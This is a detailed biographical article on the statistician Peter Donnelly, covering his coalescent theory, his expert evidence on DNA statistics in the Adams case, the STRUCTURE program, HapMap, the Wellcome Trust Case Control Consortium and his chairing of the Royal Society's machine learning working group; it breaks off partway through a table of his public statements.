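# Peter Donnelly: from Oxford statistician to founder of Genomics plc

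## From Brisbane to professorships in London, Chicago and Oxford

Sir Peter Donnelly, born in Brisbane in 1959, is an Australian-British mathematician who became a statistical geneticist at Oxford and co-founded the company Genomics. He is part of the history of AI policy because he chaired the Royal Society's Machine Learning Working Group from November 2015, according to the Society's profile *Sir Peter Donnelly FMedSci FRS*. Machine learning means programming computers to learn from examples and data instead of following hand-written rules. Donnelly came to it from the related problem of finding patterns in very large numbers of genetic variants, the places in the genome where people differ, often by a single DNA letter.

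### Education and posts up to 2001

Donnelly entered the University of Queensland a year earlier than most of his contemporaries. He started with mathematics and physics, dropped physics, and for a while considered law because he was a keen debater. In a Scientific Computing World profile, the fullest account of these years, he singles out a vacation scholarship between his third and fourth years that took him to Ted Hannan's statistics research group at the Australian National University in Canberra. "It opened my eyes to how exciting and challenging the subject could be," he said. He returned to Queensland, graduated with first-class honours (in 1980, according to the university's *Professor Peter Donnelly*), and won a Rhodes Scholarship to Oxford.

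He arrived at Balliol College in 1980, where by his own admission he worked less hard than he should have and played a good deal of rugby and cricket. His 1983 doctoral thesis, "Some interactive particle systems", dealt with stochastic processes, which are systems that change at random over time. He was already beginning to see uses for them in genetics. Academic Tree's *Peter Donnelly*, an entry in a database of who supervised whom, lists John Kingman and Dominic Welsh as his supervisors. In 1982, while Donnelly was still a student, Kingman published the theory on which much of Donnelly's early work builds.

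Britain had few openings for someone with a new doctorate in mathematics, so Donnelly took a friend's advice and went to the University of Michigan, where he spent just over a year as a visiting assistant professor of statistics. He then held a research fellowship at the University of Wales in Swansea (1984–85), followed by a lectureship in statistical science at University College London. In 1988, aged 29, he became professor of mathematical statistics and operational research at Queen Mary College, London.

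Newspapers included him in stories about an "Academic Brat Pack", and Scientific Computing World states without qualification that the chair made him the UK's youngest professor. His age on appointment is secure, but the evidence for a national record is thin. Voices from Oxford's *Prof Peter Donnelly* says only "possibly the youngest", and Bionity's *Peter Donnelly*, an old encyclopedia text, marks the claim "citation needed". None of these pages cites anyone who compared the ages of British professors in 1988, so the claim may be true but is unconfirmed.

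He was happy in London and thought hard before leaving. He moved to the University of Chicago in 1994, drawn by a joint chair in statistics and in ecology and evolution that let him assemble a team from different disciplines. Two years later Oxford approached him, and he found that decision even harder. The Oxford post was prestigious and would probably not fall vacant for another twenty years, and he also had personal reasons for taking it. He returned to Britain in 1996 as professor and head of Oxford's Department of Statistics, which he led until 2001. He told Scientific Computing World that Oxford supported him well and let the department grow, although American grants had a reputation for being more generous.

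The joint chair fits a gradual shift in his interests. The University of Warwick's *Professor Peter Donnelly FRS, FMedSci* describes his early research on mathematical and statistical problems in genetics, then his growing involvement in the science itself.

### The coalescent

Donnelly worked on the mathematics of ancestry in his first decade of research. The coalescent is a probability model that traces sampled copies of a gene backwards in time to their common ancestor. Kingman set it out in *On the Genealogy of Large Populations* as a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its present state. Older models of population genetics follow a whole population forwards through its births and deaths to see which genetic types survive. The coalescent tracks only the ancestors of the sample, which makes the calculations much shorter.

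In a population of N people, each person carries two copies of a given gene, so every generation contains 2N copies. Each copy has one parent copy in the previous generation, and in the simplest model all 2N copies are equally likely to be that parent. Two copies picked today therefore have a 1/(2N) chance of sharing a parent copy. If they do not, their parent copies have the same chance of sharing one a generation further back, and so on. On average, the two lines of descent meet after 2N generations.

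With k lineages there are k(k−1)/2 pairs, and any of those pairs might be the next to meet. (In a large population two meetings in one generation are so rare that the model ignores them.) The chance of a meeting is therefore about k(k−1)/(4N) per generation, and the expected wait while k lineages remain is

4N/(k(k−1)) generations.

Each meeting leaves one lineage fewer, and the clock starts again with k−1. To get the full depth of the tree for a sample of n copies, add up the waits from k = n down to k = 2. Since 1/(k(k−1)) equals 1/(k−1) − 1/k, nearly everything cancels, and what remains is

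4N(1 − 1/n) generations.

If N is 10,000, a figure geneticists have often used for the long-run effective size of the human population, two copies reach their common ancestor after 20,000 generations on average, and ten copies after 36,000. Ten lineages take only about 444 generations on average to become nine, while the last two take 20,000 to become one, more than half of the total. The expected time to the common ancestor never exceeds 40,000 generations, however many copies a researcher collects, so a bigger sample adds little information about the remote past.

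Mutations are added last, at random along the branches. Two copies with a distant common ancestor will therefore usually differ at more places than two with a recent one, so a statistician can infer the tree from the differences. This kind of reasoning can estimate the population size, the mutation rate and the time back to the common ancestor, according to *Cancer Evolution*, a survey of mathematical models of tumours. Researchers have applied it to cells within one body to estimate how many stem cells maintain a single pit in the lining of the colon. Donnelly's interest was in human populations. Scientific Computing World reports that he found much more genetic variation in certain African countries than in Europe, which points to a bottleneck as people moved north out of Africa. In the formula, a bottleneck is a period when N is small, so lineages merge quickly and have less time to collect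 mutations.

Kingman's tree gives the relationships among the sampled copies of a gene, but a geneticist may also want to know which of the alleles, the different forms of the gene, arose first. Donnelly's first contribution, made with Simon Tavaré in 1986, was a coalescent that keeps track of this order. They assumed that every mutation produces a form never seen before, and found the exact probabilities for the Moran model, in which one individual dies and another reproduces at each step. They then showed that the answer holds under a wide class of other patterns of reproduction. Their method gives, among other things, the distribution of the number of copies in a sample that carry the oldest allele. *Age of an allele and gene genealogies of nested subsamples for populations* (2012) credits this result to Kelly in 1977, so Donnelly and Tavaré's contribution was to derive it from the genealogy.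 The same paper notes that Kingman's coalescent lets only two lineages merge at a time, which does not suit populations where single parents can leave very large numbers of offspring.

Donnelly and Tavaré extended the idea from a sample to a whole population in *The population genealogy of the infinitely-many neutral alleles model*. Their process separates old alleles from new ones, records how common each is, and labels the new ones from oldest to youngest.

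The construction that bears Donnelly's name came a decade after the work on ages. Mathematicians had two ways of describing a very large population: the coalescent, which runs backwards in time, and the Fleming–Viot process, which runs forwards and follows the changing proportions of genetic types when the population is infinitely large. Donnelly and Kurtz (1996), in *A countable representation of the Fleming–Viot measure-valued diffusion*, combined the two in one construction. It consists of an endless list of particles at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a genetic type. At random moments a particle at a higher level takes on the type of a particle at a lower level, hence the name "lookdown process". Although types are copied only from lower levels to higher ones, the particles remain exchangeable, meaning that at any given moment reshuffling the labels would not alter the probabilities.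 The proportions of the types along the list therefore give the make-up of the population as it moves forwards. Tracing the same copying events backwards from the first n levels gives Kingman's coalescent for n copies. The abstract calls the construction an "interactive particle system", which is very nearly the title of Donnelly's thesis.

A second paper by the same pair, *Particle representations for measure-valued population models*, extended the method to a large class of neutral populations, in which an individual's type doesn't affect its chances of dying or reproducing. Mathematicians still use the construction. *Recent progress in coalescent theory* (2009) has a section on the "Donnelly-Kurtz lookdown process", and *A Λ-Fleming-Viot type model with intrinsically varying population size* (2023) uses a special case of it to prove that a new population model exists and is unique.

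At Oxford, Donnelly also worked on applying the theory to real sequences. The probability of a set of DNA sequences is a sum over every history of mergers and mutations that could have produced them, and there are far too many histories to list. Donnelly and Matthew Stephens, a postdoctoral researcher in his group, designed a rule for generating histories backwards from the data that favours the plausible ones. The user draws many histories, weights each to correct for this bias, and averages the results. *A new method for estimating the demographic history from DNA sequences* uses this rule to reconstruct how a population's size changed.

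Machine learning researchers later used the same theory. *Bayesian Agglomerative Clustering with Coalescents* (2009) uses the coalescent to arrange data points in a tree of groups, partly because the tree of any subset of a sample follows the same rule as the tree of the whole. The paper draws more on Kingman's work than on Donnelly's.

### DNA evidence and the Adams case

Donnelly's work on the statistics of genetics led him to serve as an expert witness in criminal cases, mostly appeals. He put the numbers quoted for DNA evidence into context. The central number, which is easy to misread, is the match probability, the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would share the DNA profile found at a crime scene.

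Suppose the match probability is 1 in 1 million, and 2 million other men could have committed the crime. About two of them would match by chance. The defendant also matches, so if nothing else separates the three men, the chance that he is the source of the DNA is roughly 1 in 3. The prosecutor's fallacy is to tell the jury that the chance of his innocence is 1 in 1 million, which confuses the probability of the evidence given innocence with the probability of innocence given the evidence. Balding (1997), in *Probable cause?*, compares it to reasoning from "cows have four legs" to "whatever has four legs is a cow". The defence fallacy is the opposite mistake of dismissing the DNA because two other men would match, even though it has raised the chance that the defendant is the source from about 1 in 2 million to roughly 1 in 3.

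Bayes' theorem gives the same answer and extends to other evidence. The odds of guilt after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. Here the starting odds are 1 to 2,000,000 and the ratio is 1,000,000, so the final odds are 1 to 2, a probability of one third.

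In England, the Court of Appeal addressed the fallacy in 1993, when it overturned Andrew Deen's conviction, partly because prosecution witnesses had presented a 1 in 3 million chance of the match as a 1 in 3 million chance of innocence. Denis Adams's trial for rape in January 1995 raised a harder problem. The DNA matched, and the prosecution put the match probability at 1 in 200 million, but all the other evidence favoured Adams. The victim had described a man in his twenties, and Adams was 37. She did not pick him out at an identity parade and testified that he did not look like her attacker. His girlfriend gave him an alibi. His lawyers feared that the DNA figure would overwhelm this evidence, so they called Donnelly, by then a professor in Chicago, to show the jury how to weigh all the evidence together.

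The difficulty was that nobody had measured how often guilty men produce alibi witnesses. Donnelly offered illustrative values that a juror might find reasonable. The starting odds were 200,000 to 1 against guilt, in line with the number of men in the area. The victim's failure to recognise Adams counted 9 to 1 in favour of innocence. The alibi was twice as likely if he was innocent (0.5) as if he was guilty (0.25). Multiply these and the odds before the DNA stand at 3.6 million to 1 against guilt. What happens next depends on the match probability, which the defence also disputed:

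| Match probability | Final odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million (prosecution) | about 56 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | about 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | about 0.56 to 1 | 36% |

Balding reports that the defence thought final odds as low as 3 to 1 were reasonable, which is presumably too weak for a conviction. The judge told the jurors they could use the theorem if they wished, and they convicted.

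The appeal succeeded in April 1996 because the trial judge had not properly explained what jurors should do if they preferred not to use the theorem. The defence therefore won its appeal over the handling of evidence it had introduced itself. But the court also objected to the evidence itself. In *Regina v Adams*, Lord Justice Rose held that Bayes' theorem plunges a jury into "inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". He said jurors rely on their common sense and knowledge of the world, not on a formula. He also objected that jurors who broadly agreed on the weight of some evidence might still choose different numbers for it, and that an average of those numbers would represent nobody's view.

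This last argument is weaker than it looks, because jurors disagree about an alibi whether or not they attach numbers to it, and each can do the sum with their own values and vote accordingly. The worry about artificial numbers is stronger, because no data supported the 0.25 and the 0.5, and a formula can make a guess look precise. Balding replied that jurors need some guidance, that few people could name a good alternative, and that it was troubling to keep from them what experts widely regard as the only satisfactory method for reasoning under uncertainty.

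Neither side had argued admissibility at the appeal, so the court's remarks did not bind the retrial that September. This time the prosecution objected, but the judge admitted the evidence. Statisticians for the two sides together designed a form for jurors to estimate, for example, how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely if he was not. Jurors got boxes for their answers and calculators for the arithmetic. Donnelly doubted whether this was practical. The second jury also convicted Adams, and in October 1997 the Court of Appeal, under the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Bingham, dismissed a further appeal. According to LCCSA's *R v Denis Adams (No.2)* (1997), a summary from a London solicitors' association, the court ruled that complex mathematical theorems only confuse and distract juries in straightforward rape cases.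 In *Appealing statistics* (2007), Donnelly described trying to explain the theorem to the judge and jury.

In July 1996, the Court of Appeal recommended an alternative in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, which involved a different Adams. Judges should talk about people instead of probabilities. A judge should tell the jury that perhaps four or five men in the area could have left the stain, that the defendant is one of them, and that the jury must decide on all the evidence whether it is sure that he left it. This uses the same reasoning as the count of three matching men in the example above, and it prevents the prosecutor's fallacy without a formula. It works less well for a case like that of Denis Adams. With a match probability of 1 in 200 million and some 30 million men in Britain, the expected number of other matching men is 0.15. The jury has no small group to imagine and no help in judging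 how strong an alibi would have to be to outweigh the match.

### The 2005 TED talk

Donnelly took the subject to a general audience at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford in July 2005. He began his talk, *How juries are fooled by statistics* (Donnelly, 2005), by asking whether head-tail-tail or head-tail-head takes longer to appear, on average, when a coin is tossed repeatedly. Head-tail-tail takes 8 tosses and head-tail-head takes 10, but most of the audience voted that they take equally long. The difference arises when an attempt fails on the third toss. Someone waiting for head-tail-tail who throws a head instead can use that head to begin the next attempt, while someone waiting for head-tail-head who throws a second tail has to start from nothing.

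He then turned to a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time, for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. If a million people take the test, about 100 have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 1 percent, or 9,999, also test positive. So fewer than 1 in 100 people who test positive have the disease. The structure is the same as in the DNA example, with the rarity of the disease replacing the many other possible culprits.

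His main legal example was Sally Clark, a solicitor convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. Donnelly found two errors in the use of that number. First, the witness had squared the chance of one cot death, about 1 in 8,500, which is correct only if the two deaths are independent. Unknown genetic or environmental causes could easily run in a family, and Donnelly called the assumption "palpably false". The second error came after the verdict, when a journalist wrote that 1 in 73 million was the chance that Clark was innocent. Judging her guilt requires comparing the probabilities of two very unlikely explanations, two natural deaths in one family and a mother killing two children, and the figure covers only the first. Clark won her second appeal in 2003.

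Dawid (2008), in *Statistics and law*, notes that no witness at the trial had any qualification in statistics and that nobody seriously cross-examined the calculation. Donnelly stressed this point, saying that if a paediatrician told a court he knew how to build bridges, the lawyers would send for an engineer, but when one claimed to know how to reason about chance, everyone accepted him as an expert. He asked people to recognise that they are bad at this kind of reasoning and, ideally, to do something about it. Balding had wanted lawyers and expert witnesses to learn the rules themselves. In 2019 the Council of the Inns of Court and the Royal Statistical Society published a handbook with that aim, the *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates*, which includes a worked example of both the prosecutor's fallacy and the defence fallacy.

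## The large human genetics projects and the Wellcome Trust Centre

When Donnelly gave his TED talk in July 2005, he was already helping to run two very large projects to collect DNA data. David Altshuler, a Harvard geneticist who worked with him on one of them, told Scientific Computing World that it was relatively unusual for a theorist to become involved in collecting data. Donnelly made this move gradually, and an important step was a computer program for analysing data others had collected.

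### STRUCTURE

In *Inference of Population Structure Using Multilocus Genotype Data* (2000), Pritchard, Stephens and Donnelly described a way to sort a sample of individuals into populations from their DNA alone. They began the work while staying at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, and they called their program STRUCTURE. Geneticists often need to sort samples this way, but they usually go by language, appearance or where they took the sample, which may not match the genetic divisions. If a disease study misses these divisions and one population supplies more of the patients, any variant that is common in that population will look like a cause of the disease. Hidden divisions can also distort the match probability in criminal cases.

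The input is a table of genotypes, which lists the two alleles each individual carries at each of several places in the genome. The user also chooses K, the number of populations, but doesn't have to say who belongs to which. The model assumes that each population has its own allele frequencies and that, within a population, every allele is drawn independently from those frequencies. The places must therefore not be close to each other on a chromosome, because neighbouring alleles tend to be inherited together.

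STRUCTURE can work without population labels because mixing populations leaves patterns in the genetic data. Suppose an allele has a frequency of 90 percent in one population and 10 percent in another, and a sample contains equal numbers from both. Its frequency in the whole sample is 50 percent, so if this were a single population, half the individuals should carry exactly one copy. Only 18 percent do (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and splitting the sample correctly removes this shortage. Mixing also produces correlations between distant places in the genome, because someone with an allele typical of one population at one place probably has that population's typical alleles elsewhere too. STRUCTURE looks for the grouping that removes as many of these patterns as possible.

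There are far too many groupings to try them all, so the program begins with a random one and improves it by repeating two steps:

1. Take the present grouping as correct, and draw plausible values for each population's allele frequencies and for the share of each individual's ancestry that comes from each population.
2. Take those values as correct, and draw a new population of origin for every allele copy.

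In step 2, the chance that a copy came from population k is

q<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub> / (q<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + … + q<sub>K</sub>p<sub>K</sub>),

where q<sub>k</sub> is the share of the individual's ancestry from population k and p<sub>k</sub> is the allele's frequency there. If someone's ancestry is half from each of two populations, and the allele has frequencies of 0.6 and 0.2, the chance that the copy came from the first is 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent. The program discards the early rounds, which still depend on the random start, and averages the later ones. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

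The output is a set of ancestry shares for each individual, for example 80 percent from population 1 and 20 percent from population 2. The numbering is arbitrary, and the user has to work out what the populations correspond to.

Pritchard and colleagues tested the program on 155 Taita thrushes, an endangered bird that lives in fragments of cloud forest in Kenya. The program used genotypes at only seven places in the genome, with no information about where each bird was caught. It put the probability that there were three populations at more than 99 percent. These matched three of the four forest sites almost perfectly, and the four birds from the remaining site, a tiny fragment called Yale, were grouped with those from nearby Ngangao. A handful of birds did not fit, so the researchers added the capture sites to the model to test whether these birds were migrants. Seven places in the genome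 did not hold enough information to settle this, and the answer depended heavily on how common the researchers assumed migration to be. For one bird, the probability of having no recent immigrant ancestry was 67 percent if they assumed that 5 percent of birds had some, but only 47 percent if they assumed 10 percent.

The number of populations is harder to infer than the grouping. In a simulation with two true populations, the program gave three populations a probability of 58 percent when it used data from five places in the genome. With fifteen places, it gave the correct number a probability of 99.9 percent. The paper calls its procedure for choosing the number of populations "ad hoc". Even with more data, a cluster need not be a real population. If a species lives across a continuous plain and its allele frequencies change gradually with distance, a researcher who samples it at five distant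 spots may find five clusters, although the plain has no boundaries.

In 2003 the computer scientists David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published latent Dirichlet allocation, a machine learning method for sorting unlabeled documents by topic. They had independently arrived at essentially the same model as STRUCTURE. Rong (2015), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation in STRUCTURE and Topic Models*, explains that words correspond to alleles, documents to individuals and topics to populations. An article about DNA evidence might take 60 percent of its words from a genetics topic and 40 percent from a law topic, just as a person can have ancestry from two populations. According to Rong, a faster version of STRUCTURE from 2014 uses a computing technique that Blei's group had applied to documents. Pritchard, in *Pritchard cv*, puts the citations of the original STRUCTURE paper at about 40,000.

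### HapMap and recombination hotspots

The International HapMap Project recorded common genetic variants in samples from four populations, and how those variants are correlated. Neighbouring variants are often strongly correlated, so researchers can learn a good deal about several by testing one. Donnelly was one of three co-chairs of the project's data analysis group, along with Altshuler. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Professor Sir Peter Donnelly FRS FMedSci* calls his role "pivotal".

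Recombination breaks up these correlations. It is the mixing of a parent's two copies of each chromosome when eggs and sperm are made. At a crossover, the chromosome a child inherits switches from one of the parent's copies to the other. Crossovers concentrate in short stretches called hotspots. *What's So Hot about Recombination Hotspots?* (2004) gives two reasons biologists care about them: they offer clues to how recombination starts, and they shape the correlations that geneticists hope to use to find disease genes.

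Hotspots are hard to find by comparing parents with children. The average chance of a crossover is about 1 percent per million DNA letters per generation, or 1 in 50,000 for a stretch of 2,000 letters. Even in a strong hotspot it may be only 1 in 400, so a detailed map would need an enormous number of families. But the chromosomes of unrelated people contain traces of crossovers that happened in their ancestors over thousands of generations.

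Suppose all chromosomes once had the letter A at one place and C at another. A mutation then changes A to G on one chromosome, and a second mutation changes C to T on a different chromosome. The population now contains the combinations A–C, G–C and A–T. If each mutation happened only once, G–T can arise only through a crossover between the two places, so finding all four combinations in a sample is evidence of recombination.

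Estimating a rate from such traces requires a model of the ancestry, and Donnelly's early work on the coalescent became useful here. Recombination can give neighbouring parts of a chromosome different family trees. The model gives the probability of the observed sequences for any proposed recombination rate, and the best estimate is the rate that makes those sequences most probable. Repeating this along the chromosome shows where the rate jumps. *Application of Coalescent Methods to Reveal Fine-Scale Rate Variation and Recombination Hotspots* (Fearnhead, Harding, Donnelly and colleagues, 2004) adapted these methods and assessed their power to find hotspots.

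The full calculation is too slow for long stretches of the genome. In April 2004, Gil McVean, Donnelly and others published an approximation in *Science* that considers variants two at a time. They found that most recombination happens outside genes. Holding reported in *Finding recombination hotspots* that other researchers doubted the team's claim that the method would help to locate disease genes. In October 2005, Donnelly's group published a map of the whole genome with more than 25,000 hotspots.

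A typical hotspot is 1,000 to 2,000 letters wide, and the next one is 50,000 to 100,000 letters away, according to *Initiation of Meiotic Recombination in Mammals* (2010). The total depends on the definition. *Genetic Crossovers Are Predicted Accurately by the Computed Human Recombination Map* (2010) gives nearly 33,000 for a conservative method applied to later HapMap data, and about 50,000 if weak peaks are included. The same study compared the map with present-day crossovers and could account for about 90 percent of them. This is a good test because the map is based on crossovers in distant ancestors and could easily have been wrong about new ones.

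Using the map, Donnelly and his colleagues also noticed that certain short DNA sequences were unusually common in hotspots. They found that chimpanzees have their hotspots in different places from humans, although the DNA of the two species is nearly identical. In 2010 three research groups, one of which included Donnelly and his Oxford colleague Simon Myers, linked hotspots to the gene PRDM9. Its protein attaches to particular DNA sequences, and recombination starts nearby. The part of the gene that determines which sequences the protein recognises differs greatly between humans and chimpanzees, so changes in a single gene can move hotspots throughout the genome.

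### The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium

A genome-wide association study compares hundreds of thousands or more genetic variants between people with and without a disease or trait. If an allele is clearly more common among patients, it or something near it in the genome may affect risk. By the mid-2000s HapMap had shown which variants to test, and new chips could test half a million at once, but it was unclear whether the method would work for common diseases. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which Donnelly chaired, brought together more than 50 British research groups to test this. McDonald (2007), in *Common variants, common disease*, dates the idea to 2004 and says the main aim was always to see whether a study of this size was feasible. Matthew Brown, one of the consortium's principal investigators, told her that a year before the results some people still expected it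 to fail.

The consortium studied about 2,000 patients with each of seven conditions: bipolar disorder, coronary artery disease, Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the bowel), high blood pressure, rheumatoid arthritis, type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes. It compared all seven groups with the same 3,000 controls, half from a long-running study of people born in 1958 and half blood donors. Separate control groups of this size would have required 21,000 people. The drawback of sharing was that nobody had checked the controls for every disease, and some certainly had high blood pressure. The consortium calculated that if 5 percent of the controls had the disease in question, the effect would be like losing a tenth of the sample.

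For example, the risk allele of one variant on chromosome 9 made up 55.4 percent of the copies in patients with coronary artery disease and 47.4 percent in the controls. With about 4,000 copies in the patients and 6,000 in the controls, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 1 percentage point. The 8-point gap is very strong evidence that the variant is associated with the disease, even though nearly half the copies in the controls are also the risk allele.

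#### The threshold

Many medical studies accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. About 470,000 variants passed the consortium's quality checks, so this standard would have produced more than 23,000 false signals. The consortium chose a stricter threshold of 5 in 10 million. For a variant as common as the one on chromosome 9, this threshold requires a gap of about 5 percentage points.

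The published justification does not rest on the number of tests. It asks how likely a signal is to be real, using the same reasoning as Donnelly's medical test in the TED talk:

odds that a signal is real = odds beforehand × power ÷ threshold.

Power is the chance that the study detects a real effect. The consortium supposed that the genome has about a million independent regions and that ten of them contain a detectable gene for a given disease, so the odds beforehand are 1 to 100,000. With a power of 0.5, the results are:

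| Threshold | Odds that a signal is real |
|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 5 in 1 million | 1 to 1 |
| 5 in 10 million | 10 to 1 |

The weak point is the guess of ten genes. The consortium acknowledged that the starting odds could be off by a factor of about ten in either direction, which would put the final odds anywhere from 1 to 1 to 100 to 1. The formula also implies that small studies need stricter thresholds than large ones because they have less power, though in practice they often used looser ones.

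#### The results

The consortium published its results in June 2007, reporting 24 signals that passed the threshold. Nine were for Crohn's disease, seven for type 1 diabetes, three each for rheumatoid arthritis and type 2 diabetes, one each for coronary artery disease and bipolar disorder, and none for high blood pressure. About half of the signals repeated earlier findings, which gave some reassurance that the method worked. By the time of publication, other studies had confirmed all but one of the new signals they had tried to replicate. *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* (2025), a history of the field, calls the study a "compelling affirmation" that comparing patients with controls could find genetic variants linked to common diseases.

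Hidden populations, the problem that had prompted STRUCTURE, could have undermined these results. STRUCTURE was too slow for so much data, so the consortium used an older statistical method to look for differences in ancestry. The consortium excluded 153 people with recent ancestry from outside Europe. Among the rest, allele frequencies varied strongly between British regions at only 13 places in the genome, including the gene that lets adults digest milk. None of the disease signals came from those places.

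The signals provide little information about causes. Since neighbouring variants are correlated, the variant on the chip may only be a marker for an untested one. The consortium could therefore identify a region, using recombination hotspots to help decide where it ended, but could not tell which gene in the region mattered. The signal for coronary artery disease spans more than 100,000 letters of DNA. The region includes two genes that help control cell division, but the strongest variant lies some distance from both, and the consortium did not know how it affects the heart. One of the Crohn's signals peaks inside a gene that is active in the brain, but a neighbouring gene that affects immune cells is a more plausible candidate. Identifying the causes requires more detailed sequencing and then laboratory experiments.

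Most of the effects were also small. People with two copies of the risk allele on chromosome 9 had odds of coronary artery disease 1.9 times those of people with none, which was typical of the signals in the study. A single variant of this kind poorly predicts whether a particular person will fall ill, so later researchers added many of them together in polygenic risk scores.

The lack of a signal also does not rule out a gene's involvement. The study had only a 43 percent chance of detecting an allele that raises risk by 30 percent, and the chip covered rare variants poorly. The study may have found no signals for high blood pressure because the common variants involved have weaker effects, because the chip missed them, or because too many of the controls had the condition.

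Donnelly went on to lead a second consortium with a larger sample, which studied more than 20 conditions in over 60,000 people, according to Gene Forum's conference biography, *Sir Peter Donnelly*. The same biography credits him with leading the genotyping of UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers.

### Directorship and honours

In 2007, the year of the consortium's results, Donnelly became director of the Wellcome Trust Centre for Human Genetics in Oxford. Sources disagree about when he left. Gene Forum gives 2017, also the year he became chief executive of Genomics, while *Professor Sir Peter Donnelly*, a page from Oxford's Centre for Personalised Medicine, gives 2018. Neither mentions a month or a successor.

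The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2006, before the consortium had published its main results. He received a knighthood in the 2019 Birthday Honours for "services to the understanding of human genetics in ...". The full citation, reproduced in a Genomics plc press release (2019), credits the consortium with revolutionising the understanding of common diseases and "opening the door to treatments" for millions of patients. The first claim is easier to defend than the second, because much more work is needed to develop a drug after finding a signal in a region of the genome. The citation also mentions his work for the Royal Society on machine learning.

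Donnelly has won prizes in both statistics and genetics, including the Royal Statistical Society's Guy Medal in Silver and a lifetime achievement award from the American Society of Human Genetics. The Royal Society awarded him its Gabor Medal in 2021 for his work on human disease and his statistical methods, and credited him with "transforming the understanding of meiotic recombination".

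## How he came to chair the Royal Society's machine learning working group

Donnelly took charge of a project that others had designed. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, held a conference on machine learning in May 2015. A small group drafted terms for a policy project over the summer, and the Society's Council, its governing body, approved them in September. On 20 November the Society launched the project and named Donnelly chair of the working group that would lead it. Documents from the time record these steps but not why the Society chose him.

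### From the conference to the launch

The Royal Society's *Machine learning* summarises the talks given at the conference on 22 May 2015. Geoffrey Hinton explained deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor, described a different approach, in which a program represents its uncertainty as probabilities. The program updates these as data come in, using Bayes' theorem, which Donnelly had once tried to teach to a jury.

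Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. He wanted to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that learns from raw data and can handle a wide range of tasks. DeepMind's programs already beat professional players at many old Atari games, and he named Go as one of the next tests.

Hermann Hauser, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist, wrote the foreword to the summary with Robert Ghanea-Hercock. They acknowledged a "heated public debate" about the ethics of future AI but wanted people to consider its practical value too. They expected the greatest early benefits in medical diagnosis, the analysis of disease and drug development.

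Over the summer a Core Group of eight met under Ottoline Leyser, a plant biologist. Its members included Ghahramani, Hassabis and Hauser, but not Donnelly. The Royal Society's *Project scope* lists four aims: to make policymakers, industry and the public more aware of machine learning, to improve public debate about it, to identify the scientific, social, ethical and legal problems it raised, and to work out how Britain could benefit. The project would cover only uses that already existed or were 5 to 10 years away. It would not cover in detail robotics and drones, employment, or automated decisions within government, because other bodies had studied or were studying them.

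The short time horizon in Donnelly's later statements was therefore part of the terms he inherited. He may well have agreed with it, but it is not evidence that he personally thought longer-term risks were unimportant.

The Royal Society (2015) announced a working group of fifteen, including Donnelly. Only Ghahramani, Hassabis and Hauser had been in the Core Group. Several of the newcomers were computer scientists, among them Nick Jennings, Neil Lawrence and Mirella Lapata. Others came from law (Roger Brownsword), cognitive science (Margaret Boden), robotics (Sabine Hauert) and mathematics (Marcus du Sautoy). Like Donnelly, Janet Thornton worked on biological data, and she had directed the European Bioinformatics Institute. Yee Whye Teh, who worked on machine learning at Oxford, was the first author of the paper that used the coalescent to arrange data points in trees.

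When the project began, Hassabis was the only member listed with a post at a large technology company. Three more members took such posts before the group published its final report, the Royal Society's *Machine learning* (2017). Teh joined DeepMind in August 2016, Lawrence joined Amazon the next month, and Ghahramani became chief scientist at Uber in March 2017. By then, four of the fourteen members listed in the report, which leaves out Lapata, had posts at companies that depended on machine learning. Donnelly's entry gives only his Oxford posts, although he had co-founded Genomics in 2014. According to the report, members acted as individuals and declared any potential conflicts of interest. These jobs are relevant because the group advised against general regulation of the technology, though there is no sign that they shaped its advice.

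### Why the Society chose him

The launch announcement lists Donnelly's posts but gives no reason for choosing him, and neither he nor the Society appears to have published one. Wikipedia uses the word "elected", but the Society's documents on the project mention no vote. The word may come from his Royal Society profile, where "Elected 2006", the year he became a Fellow, appears directly above the list of his committees.

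That list does show that the Society knew him well. He chaired one of its sectional committees, on patterns in populations, from December 2006 to November 2010. He then sat on the Council until November 2012, so he had left nearly three years before it approved the machine learning project. He had also led collaborations of hundreds of scientists, including the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium. This record made him a safe choice, but other Fellows had sat on the Council or run large projects, so it does not explain why the Society picked him.

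Donnelly's background in statistics may better explain why he was chosen. Machine learning draws heavily on statistics, and his program STRUCTURE uses the same model as a well-known machine learning method. He could follow the technical arguments even though he worked outside the field. He also ran a medical research centre, and the conference had identified medicine as the area most likely to benefit early. Two of the project's four aims concerned public understanding, and Donnelly had explained probability to juries and to a TED audience.

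Ghahramani looks like a more obvious candidate. He was a Fellow of the Society, worked on machine learning, and had helped to draft the terms. The Society may have passed him over because the group was likely to ask for money. Its report did recommend more government funding for master's courses and doctoral places in machine learning, and a geneticist could make that request more convincingly than a professor who would gain students from it. But this is a guess. The Society may have asked Ghahramani first, and he may have declined.

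### His statements as chair

Donnelly spoke about AI on at least seven public occasions between 2015 and 2018, in more than one role:

| Date | Occasion | Role |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Statement at the project's launch | Chair |
| April 2016 | Letter to a House of Commons committee | Chair, on behalf of the group |
| January 2017 | Royal Society panel | Listed by his Oxford posts |
| April 2017 | Comments on the group's report | Chair |
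| October 2017 | Podcast interview | For the working group |
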